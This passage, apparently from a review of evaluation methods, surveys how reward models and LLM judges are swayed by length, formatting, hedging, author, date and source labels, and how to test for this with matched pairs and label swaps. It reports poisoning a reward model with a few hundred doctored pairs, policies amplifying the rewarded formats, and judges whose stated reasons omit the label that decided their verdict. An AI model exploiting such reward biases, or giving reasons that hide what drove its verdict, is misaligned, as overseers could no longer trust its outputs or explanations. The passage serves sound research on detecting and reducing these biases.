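The reward models in PRISM were not given author names, so they could recognise language models only by their style, as the 97.1% classifier described earlier did. If one language model's answers win 70% of their comparisons, the activations that respond to its phrasing are higher on average in chosen responses, and the gradient raises the weights on those activations. A predictor that could recognise only this language model would learn to give its answers a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Some LLM judges receive an explicit author label, which makes the recognition easier.

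The PRISM results look consistent with this process. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as users did (Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order). But users may like a model partly for its phrasing, and in that case the weight on phrasing measures something they want. The drop in performance described earlier, on new pairs in which a generally preferred model wrote the worse answer, is stronger evidence of this process.

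A rater's background, like the date in a prompt, can affect the score gap only in combination with a feature that differs between the responses. For example, a reward model could learn that a certain style of question goes with a preference for plain answers.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs randomly held out from training. This reveals whether the model has memorised individual pairs, since memorising those doesn't help with new ones, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because the test set has the same mix of authors, raters and lengths as the training set. The length-only rule scores 65% in training and about the same in the test, which looks like successful generalisation. It would score 50% on pairs in which the longer response wins half the time.

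Overall accuracy can also hide uneven performance. In the 65% dataset, a reward model with 70% accuracy might be right in 90% of the pairs where the longer response won and in only 33% of the others. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore reports the two groups separately. In its test data, the chosen response was longer in 58% of pairs, so a model could raise its overall accuracy by favouring longer responses.

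*Patterning in Practice* reports results for a nine-billion-parameter reward model on a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model was right 87.6% of the time when the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but 42.4% of the time when the incorrect answer was. Its overall accuracy of 66.9% does not show this gap.

Verhoeven and colleagues split the data by user, so a reward model could not raise its test accuracy by learning one person's habits. Responses from all 21 language models could still appear in both the training and test sets, so some of the 63% accuracy on PRISM may come from recognising which model wrote a response. They recommend testing on whole groups of users, or all responses from certain language models, that were left out of training. They did not run such a test, so the size of any inflation in the PRISM accuracy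 is unknown.

In their main experiment, Puri and Prakash used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 to write the test pairs, so a reward model that had only learned DeepSeek's style would not have scored better on the test. But both sets came from the same procedure for writing prompts, and a cue introduced there could still have carried over.

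## How strongly length and formatting sway reward scores

Ordinary held-out pairs cannot reveal a shortcut, so researchers change a response's style, keep its content the same as far as they can, and check whether the score changes. If it does, they still have to decide whether the change is justified, since some formatting helps the reader. A stricter test compares a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, because a higher score for the wrong answer is hard to justify.

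### A plain right answer against a polished wrong one

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a stricter test, with about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct response and the faulty one, so a reward model can't use authorship to tell them apart. For the harmful prompts, a different model wrote the bad responses. GPT-4o also supplied every response in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

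A correct short answer to a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. A wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. Liu and colleagues gave a similar pair to a reward model with eight billion parameters, which scored the correct sentence 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a seven-word closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

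Each prompt's correct and wrong responses are both written in three styles, which makes nine pairings per prompt. In the easy split, the correct response has the more elaborate style. In the hard split, the wrong response does, and in the normal split the styles match. The table gives accuracy in percent for three models from the 2024 paper and one from 2026.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
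|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B baseline (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. The Skywork model, which had the best average in 2024, scored 42 points lower on the hard split than on the easy one. Its hard accuracy was nearly 50%, which means that an elaborate style raised an answer's score roughly as much as being correct did. Style had a larger effect than correctness in mathematics and code, where hard accuracy was 28.4% and 30.7%, so the wrong answer won about seven times in ten. SOLAR did better on the hard split than on the easy one, though by a smaller margin, which suggests that it gives plainer answers higher scores. The normal split alone would not have been enough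 to see this, since SOLAR and the Gemma model are only three points apart there.

The Gemma model is the unmodified nine-billion-parameter baseline from *Patterning in Practice*, described earlier. Its scores show that ordinary training on a popular open dataset still produces the old gap, but it is not one of the best reward models of 2026. *Patterning in Practice* calls the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, trained on 26 million curated pairs, the state of the art in resisting length and formatting on this benchmark.

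The three versions differ in content as well as style, so the gap does not measure style alone. The correct chat answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the short version and 351 in the detailed one, so the short version must leave things out. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without altering the content, yet the correct safety responses shrank from 385 tokens to 172. In the cat example, the formatted answer explains the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, but the plain-text answer mentions none of them. Some of the reward for "style" may therefore be for extra information. That does not justify preferring a wrong answer, but it makes the gap a poor estimate of how much the formatting itself affects the score.

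There is some evidence that RM-Bench predicts how useful a reward model is for training. Across four reward models and the policies trained with them, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results on other tasks, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested which formats matter by pairing responses that contained a given format with versions that had it removed. It used 200 pairs for each of six features: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure". A judge unaffected by a feature would pick the response that has it 50% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge, and three reward models picked the response with the feature, counting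 a tie as half a win.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

GPT-4 favoured every feature, though it called 53% of the list pairs a tie. Lists had a 71% win rate with GPT-4, according to the detailed counts in the paper's appendix. The reward models agreed on little besides bold type. FsfairX rejected the response with emojis in 85% of pairs. It may have learned this from its training data, where emojis were slightly more common in rejected responses (0.61%) than in chosen ones (0.49%).

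These win rates measure how consistent a preference is, but not how large it is. A reward model that added 0.01 to the score for bold type would always pick the bold version of two otherwise identical answers, but so small a bonus would rarely change which of two different answers scored higher. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting did change GPT-4's choice between different answers, though two are too few to show how common this is. GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, then reversed the ranking once A had bold type.

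The paper's human evidence comes from visitors to a chatbot arena, not from people judging the edited pairs. Zhang and colleagues found bold type in 7.6% of the winning responses and 4.5% of the losing ones, so when only one of the two answers had bold type, it won at least 63% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 55% for lists. Stronger chatbots may use more bold type, so the arena data cannot show how much of this is due to the formatting. According to the paper, people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, but both were slightly more common in winning answers in the arena too.

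*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with people more directly. A language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to make them more structured, and three people judged each pair. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features in the study. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the structured answer had won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was structured.

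The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% could come from a modest bonus for structure rather than an exaggerated bias. In the training data, the two answers also differed in content, which often outweighed the structure. The rewritten pairs had nearly the same content, so even a modest bonus would decide most of them. The people who judged those pairs favoured structure about as often as the reward models did.

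### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much data it takes to create a format bias. They removed the pairs containing a given format from a dataset of 71,600 pairs, then added pairs whose responses differed only in that the chosen one had the format. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it picked the formatted response.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold win rate | List win rate |
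|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few are enough because the remaining data contains no examples in which the format loses, and because the two responses in an added pair differ only in format, so training can reduce the loss on that pair only by rewarding the format. Ordinary preference data is rarely so one-sided. The researchers also made the test pairs the same way as the added ones, so the win rates could be lower on other kinds of text.

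They then used the biased reward models to select responses and train policies. In best-of-n selection with a reward model biased towards both bold type and lists, the share of selected responses with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as *n* increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The growth is limited because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the policy already writes.

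Training has no such limit. In offline DPO, the policy writes its responses once, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. In iterative DPO, the updated policy writes new responses each round, so it can build on whatever scored well in the last one. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also trains on new responses throughout. The table shows the percentage of responses with each format. All the policies started from the same model, which rarely used bold.

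| Policy | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 |
| Iterative DPO from earlier work | 41.5 | 48.7 |

The offline and iterative DPO runs used the same number of prompts, so the difference between them comes from writing new responses between rounds. Other researchers trained the policy in the last row, using a reward model built on a larger, undoctored dataset. That policy produced more bold type than any policy trained on the doctored rewards, so ordinary preference data can evidently lead to as much bold type as a deliberate attack.

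### Longer answers do not always score higher

The evidence on length is more mixed. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on the school mathematics problems described earlier. Each model chose between an incorrect answer and a correct one, which was either of ordinary length or padded. DeBERTa is an older model, the three Skywork models belong to the V2 family, and the fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how often each model picked the correct answer.

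| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at ordinary length, but padding the correct answer was enough to raise its accuracy to 84%. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, a correction that seems to have gone too far. But a language model with eight billion parameters wrote the padding, and it may have added mistakes or confusing steps. If the newer reward models gave lower scores because of these, some of the drop would be justified.

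Length also had a modest effect in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where models picked the more verbose rewrite 60.1% of the time. With only 100 questions, that is not very far from an even split. The paper's example of a verbose rewrite also adds facts. It expands a statement that exercise is good for the heart by adding a suggestion to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day.

Selecting responses for a training dataset is closer to ordinary use. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several responses to each of about 30,000 expert-level questions and kept the one that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above) scored highest. The responses in the dataset average more than 5,000 characters, longer than those in earlier datasets. This is not evidence of a length bias, because expert-level questions call for detail and an average doesn't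 show whether longer candidates tended to be chosen.

Testing whether a reward model favors longer answers requires comparing answers to the same prompt. Some prompts need long answers and also tend to get high scores, which creates a correlation between length and reward even if length never affects the choice between two answers. When Fein and colleagues pooled all the prompts in RewardBench 2, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.47 for the four newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. When they compared 64 answers to the same prompt on a different benchmark, it averaged only 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. The two tests used different texts, so the drop is not entirely due to the pooling. The smaller figure is more relevant to best-of-n and rejection sampling, which also compare answers to the same prompt.

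### Confidence, jargon and the order of options

Expressed doubt affects reward models more than padding affects the newer ones. Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers and compared them with plainly stated wrong ones. The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 23 to 31 points for the three Skywork models. Preferring a direct correct answer to a hedged one is reasonable, but on school mathematics the four newer models also unreasonably preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones at least 94% of the time. On a set of general-knowledge questions, however, the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 63% of cases.

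In a related test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A sound reward model would favour high confidence only on correct answers. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reward models conflicted most clearly with human preferences on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for each. Across all five features in the study, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The training data seems too balanced to explain why the models favored jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer had won just 54.4% of the time.

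The LLM judges picked the answer that flattered or agreed with the user more about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' rate was close to the human one, but a user's wrong suggestion could still sway them on questions of fact. When Fein and colleagues added such a suggestion to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

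The order of options in a question also affects scores. When the prompt listed four possible answers in a sentence, the newer models were usually more accurate if the correct answer came first, and DeBERTa if it came last. On school mathematics, the difference was 4 to 24 points for the newer models and 37 for DeBERTa. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was only 2 to 3 points for the newer models.

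The effect of model-specific style, introduced earlier, rests on a different kind of measurement. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was according to one language model, and subtracted the median for a panel of nine others:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}(s_{\text{others}})$$

Here $s_m$ is the log-probability of the response per byte of text. A high Δs means the text is more typical of model *m* than of the other models. The correlations given earlier correspond to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% for the most affected language models. The test used responses without rewriting them, so it cannot show whether reward models score a model's typical phrasing higher for its own sake or because it tends to appear in better answers.

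### What a rewriter changes besides the style

Most of the controlled tests use a language model to rewrite responses, and it rarely changes only what the researchers asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is supposed to change. They also had responses rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back again. The reward scores did not return to their original distribution, as they would have if the rewriter had changed only the sentiment.

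Suppose that a reward model adds 0.2 to the score for a positive tone and 0.3 for correct spelling, and that a positive film review with typing errors scores 1.0. A rewriter makes the review negative but also corrects the spelling, so the new score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that a positive tone lowers the score by 0.1. Reber and colleagues propose rewriting the negative version back to positive, which scores 1.3, and comparing the two rewrites. Both have correct spelling, so the difference of 0.2 is the true effect of tone.

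In general, let τ be the effect of the feature under test, *u* the reward for everything else about the original that the rewriter might change, and *u*′ and *u*″ the corresponding rewards after one and two rewrites. For an original that has the feature, the two comparisons give

$$\text{one rewrite: } \tau + (u - u'), \qquad \text{two rewrites: } \tau + (u'' - u')$$

The second error averages out to zero if *u*′ and *u*″ have the same average. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if the reward for those side effects adds to the reward for the rest of the text. They present these conditions as sufficient, and do not claim that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

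The first assumption is hard to satisfy for length, because shortening and lengthening a text have different side effects, which may not cancel. A model that shortens a text has to drop facts, while one that lengthens it may add facts or repeat what is there. These changes may not even be side effects, since an answer can hardly become much longer without adding or repeating content. The instruction to the rewriter therefore determines what the test measures, and "add detail" and "repeat yourself" could give opposite results for the same reward model.

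The studies above are exposed to this problem to different degrees. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares two rewrites, as the method requires. In RM-Bench, the formatted answer is GPT-4o's original, the plain one is a rewrite of it, and the short one is a rewrite of the plain one. Comparisons across styles therefore also compare texts that have been rewritten a different number of times. The padded mathematics answers are single rewrites. A program can remove bold type by deleting the asterisks, and the test of hedging used a fixed phrase, so neither needed a rewriter. Those two results are therefore among the most secure, although the hedging result may not hold for other ways of expressing doubt.

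Asking people to judge the same rewritten pairs avoids part of the problem. If a rewrite accidentally adds a useful fact, that fact may lead raters to prefer the new version and also raise its reward score. A disagreement between the raters and the reward model still shows that the model departs from human preference on those texts, even if nobody can say which of the rewriter's changes caused it.

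## Author, source and date labels shown to a judge

An LLM judge reads everything in its prompt, which may include a filename, byline or date as well as the response. A label shows the judge who the author is, whereas the reward models in the earlier sections had to infer this from style. Labels are also easier to test than style because researchers can change them without rewriting the text.

### Swapping labels between two answers

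Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers to factual questions, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, the prompt included one made-up sentence about each response, such as one dating the first to 2025 and another dating the second to 1950. The judge picked the better response and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped only the two sentences and asked again. They tested six kinds of label: source (expert, human, LLM or unknown), date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

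The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after a swap. Its tables report something slightly different, the change in how often the judge picks the first response:

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{old, new})$$

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the underlying rates for GPT-4o on factual answers. GPT-4o picked the first response in 72% of pairs when it had the 2025 date and in 42% when it had the 1950 date, a shift of 30 points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. Averaged over both date assignments, the response with the newer date won 65% of the time. Without a label effect this would be 50%, because each response gets each date once.

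The table shows the shifts on stories, in percentage points.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over LLM | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

For Claude 3 Haiku, a shift of 71 points means the story with the newer date won more than 85% of the time. The judges also favoured older authors. Gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect, with shifts between −6 and +8 points. A few close decisions among 100 pairs could produce shifts of that size, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

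Marioriyad and colleagues rank the sources as expert, human, LLM and unknown, in that order. The evidence for ranking "human" above "LLM" is better than the evidence for ranking "expert" above "human" or "LLM" above "unknown". They tested the expert label only with GPT-4o, on factual answers, and against "unknown", where the shift was 18 points compared with 7 for "human". The gap between "LLM" and "unknown" was just 2 to 5 points.

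### Why the judge's reasons are a poor audit

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of a judge's written reasons that explicitly mention the label. On stories, it was at most 5% for dates and 1.5% for sources. In the 2025 version of the study, the rate was zero throughout, and the judges justified their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness.

A judge that explained its verdicts accurately would need to mention the date only when the date decided the verdict. The date decided GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30% of the pairs of factual answers, yet GPT-4o never mentioned it. Mentions also don't show where a label had an effect. Gemma cited the date in 46% of its reasons on factual answers and in none on stories, although the date shifted its verdicts by similar amounts (37 and 31 points). Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual answers,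 where that label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Someone who searched the judges' reasons for mentions of labels would miss most of the date's effect and overestimate the effect of ethnicity.

The output format may partly explain this. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the judge was explaining a verdict it had already written. Judges that write an analysis first might mention labels more often, though the 2025 paper cites work in which reasoning models followed planted hints and rarely mentioned them.

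Swapping the labels is a better audit because it measures what the judge does. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) extends this audit to the judge's explanations. Its criterion, cue invariance, requires the verdict and the measurable properties of the explanation to stay the same when researchers hide the labels, invert them or replace them with uninformative ones.

### Institutions, experts and human authors

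Some conferences now allow LLMs in peer review, where the judge may see the authors' names and institutions. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 machine-learning papers with invented author details. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated a paper higher when it was attributed to a top university than to a lower-ranked one in about 26% of comparisons, and lower in about 7%. The rest were ties. Some reviews openly cited the affiliation, and one called a Carnegie Mellon address a good sign.

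With Ministral 8B, about 94% of comparisons were ties. But when the researchers calculated the average rating implied by the model's probabilities, the top university won about 68% of comparisons and lost about 28%. They call this a hidden bias. Like the win rates for bold type, these percentages show how consistent the bias is but not how large it is.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten published papers. Papers attributed to less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in all three fields tested. The effects on rejection were smaller, and most were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

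Signs of authority do not always influence models, however. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding a citation, real or fake, made seven models hallucinate more often, but the prestige of the cited venue made little difference. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that grade the work of AI agents. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length, while one that asserted a verdict swayed the judges substantially. The effect was largest when the verdict came from a domain expert and smallest when it came from an earlier LLM judge.

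In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) paired 30 of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retell one anecdote in different styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked 556 people and 13 language models to choose the passage that better matched each style. The table shows how often the people and the models chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Language models |
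|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Reversing the labels shifted the models' judgments by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models, so Queneau's fame does not explain the result.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that author labels swayed people more than they swayed language models. 505 people and three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. People gave comments with fallacies an average of 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written and 2.53 when they were labeled as AI-written. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. These models may have been newer and better than those that judged imitations of style, but the task was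 also different, because a fallacy is a definite error that a judge can look for, while the quality of an imitation is a matter of taste.

### Small average effects in newer judges

Labels still affect judges from late 2026. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four without AI help and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

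Naming an AI as the author, rather than Sergey or no author, changed the average score by −0.09 for GPT, +0.12 for Claude and −0.20 for Gemini. Some effects on single documents were larger. A filename naming Claude instead of a rival raised Claude's score for an exam answer by 0.75 and lowered its score for a book extract by 0.56. Among 90 AI-written texts in a second study, about 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts for Claude, compared with about 63% for the other two judges. A test that reports only the average label effect could therefore show almost no effect even when labels change individual decisions.

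An author's apparent nationality has had mixed effects. Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese individuals. In Popov's first study, naming Chen instead of Sergey as the author lowered scores by about 0.05 for Claude and Gemini and made no difference for GPT.

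### When the judge wrote the answer

Judges often score their own answers higher than those of other models. They could be responding to a label, to recognisable style, or to neither. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better.

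A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer over a correct one with an average probability of 35.3%. The probability was only 6.5 points lower for the replacements, so most of the apparent self-preference was ordinary error. About half of the examples from the earlier experiments that the researchers repeated remained statistically significant after this correction.

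*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of labels by removing differences in writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing stories. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections overall, after the analysis controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The researchers then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and told the judge, truthfully or not, that they were its own or another language model's. The table shows the average scores on a seven-point scale.

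| Actual source | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the actual source made no measurable difference. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

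In ordinary text, a judge can favour its own writing without any label. When the filename named no author in Popov's second study, GPT scored texts from its own developer's model 0.34 points higher than expected from its general strictness and other judges' scores for the same texts. Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 higher, and Claude scored its own 0.28 lower. Switching the label on these texts from a rival's name to the judge's own had less effect, adding 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, with no clear effect for Claude.

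A judge may prefer its own answers because they suit its taste or because it recognizes them. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found evidence for recognition by replacing two words in a judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then identified their own answers less reliably and preferred their own wrong answers less often. The edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer, so a loss of quality cannot explain most of the change.

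Next, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the competing model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. If style were the only cue, self-preference should have disappeared, but it increased. Their explanation is that when the styles match, the judge favours the answer it agrees with, usually its own.

### When a date or source is legitimate evidence

In the label-swap experiments, the labels carried no information about the text, but nothing in the judge's input showed this. If swapping labels changes the verdict, the judge is using them, but that is not always a mistake. If two answers give different names for a country's prime minister, a judge that cannot look up the answer should favour the one from this month over the one from ten years ago. The same dates would not help it choose between two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational.

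How much a label should change a judge's estimate also depends on what the judge can tell from the text. Suppose a reliable date multiplies the odds that one answer is right by four. If the text gives no clue, the judge's probability for that answer should rise from 50% to 80%. If the text already makes the other answer 99% likely to be right, the date should lower that only to 96%.

In the 2026 label-swap study, changing the date label shifted five of the six judges more on factual answers than on stories. That would be reasonable if some of the factual answers could have gone out of date. The shifts on stories are harder to defend, and the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had its largest shift on stories. A clearer test would compare questions whose answers change over time with questions whose answers do not.

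Search engines take dates into account for time-sensitive queries. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages, gave the oldest date to the top passage and the newest to the last, and had the models rank them again. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, out of a possible 90. Any change in which passages made the top ten would have moved it forward, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates. In a second test, they took pairs of equally relevant passages and dated the one the model preferred 1980 and the other 2025, which reversed up to 25% of preferences on average. They didn't repeat either test with the dates reversed, so some of these changes may be ordinary instability.

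A label is also only as reliable as whoever supplies it. A date from a publisher's records is evidence of when a text was published, but the word "expert" in a filename is poor evidence that an expert wrote it, because anyone can put it there.

### What hiding labels can and cannot fix

Removing a label from the prompt removes its effect, whichever way the label biases the judge and however much the effect varies between documents. Telling the judge to be fair is less reliable, because Howell and colleagues cite studies in which such instructions reduced bias only superficially. Deleting the field for every response is better than filling it with a placeholder, because "unknown source" ranked last in the label-swap tests.

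Popov also suggests averaging the scores of several judges. This should reduce effects that differ from judge to judge, but not those that the judges share. In the second study, all three judges scored texts with an AI's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than texts with a human name, so averaging their scores would not remove that penalty.

A judge can sometimes identify an author from the text even when the label is hidden. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Rewriting can also disguise an author's style, but Mahbub and Feng's tests with paraphrased answers show that a judge may still favour an answer because both make the same mistake.

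Hiding dates also removes useful evidence about questions whose answers change over time. For those questions, a developer can give the judge an up-to-date reference answer so it can check the content without the date.

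## Test pairs matched on time, length and author

Hiding labels from a judge does not help if the test pairs themselves reward a shortcut, as randomly held-out pairs can. Researchers avoid this by testing on matched pairs, in which the two texts are alike on a confounder, so that it cannot explain which one won. For pairs built from votes, the procedure has six steps:

1. List everything besides quality that could affect the votes, such as posting time, author, community, length and formatting.
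2. Pair texts that answer the same prompt, or at least appeared in the same community.
3. Limit the time between the two posts.
4. Require a clear gap in votes, so that a few stray votes cannot decide the label.
5. Balance length, so that the longer text wins half the time.
6. Train predictors that see only the metadata, and check that they do no better than chance on the finished pairs.

The last step needs enough pairs to be informative. The accuracy of random guessing on *N* pairs has a standard error of 50/√*N* percentage points, which is 1.6 points for 1,000 pairs and 0.5 for 10,000. A metadata-only baseline could easily score 52% on 1,000 pairs by chance, but the same score on 10,000 pairs suggests that a confounder remains.

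### Posts a few seconds apart

Hessel, Lee and Mimno (2017), in *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock*, applied most of this procedure to captioned images from six Reddit communities. They tested whether a post's content could predict its popularity after controlling for timing. Timing mattered a great deal. In aww, a community for cute animals, posts from around 6 a.m. averaged a score of about 64, and posts from around 7 a.m. about 93.

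An earlier method divided each post's score by the average for the surrounding hour. Hessel and colleagues found several problems with it. The expected score can change a lot within an hour, and one very popular post raises the average, which lowers the adjusted score of every post near it. A small community may also have too few posts to average. In FoodPorn, only 44% of posts had at least five others in the window.

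Comparing two posts directly requires no average. The researchers paired posts from the same community, keeping the time gaps between them small. They ignored posts with a score below 2, and required the winner to score at least 20 points more than the loser and at least twice as high. Lowering the 20-point minimum to 4 gave similar results in most of the experiments.

They then compared several predictors on the pairs. One always picked the earlier post. Another was a small neural network that took the minute, hour, weekday and year of both posts as input. A third used the authors' records in the community, including how often their previous posts and comments had done well. The content model used the caption and the image. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column covers a separate test on people.

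| Community | Pairs | Average gap | Earlier post | Time network | Author record | Content | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pics | 44,000 | 15 seconds | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| aww | 33,000 | 15 seconds | 51.7 | 50.2 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| cats | 15,000 | 7 minutes | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 65.9 | 59.6 |
| MakeupAddiction | 10,000 | 24 minutes | 48.9 | 50.4 | 60.9 | 67.7 | 62.2 |
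| FoodPorn | 8,000 | 53 minutes | 48.6 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| RedditLaqueristas | 9,000 | 14 minutes | 48.7 | 50.6 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 67.2 |

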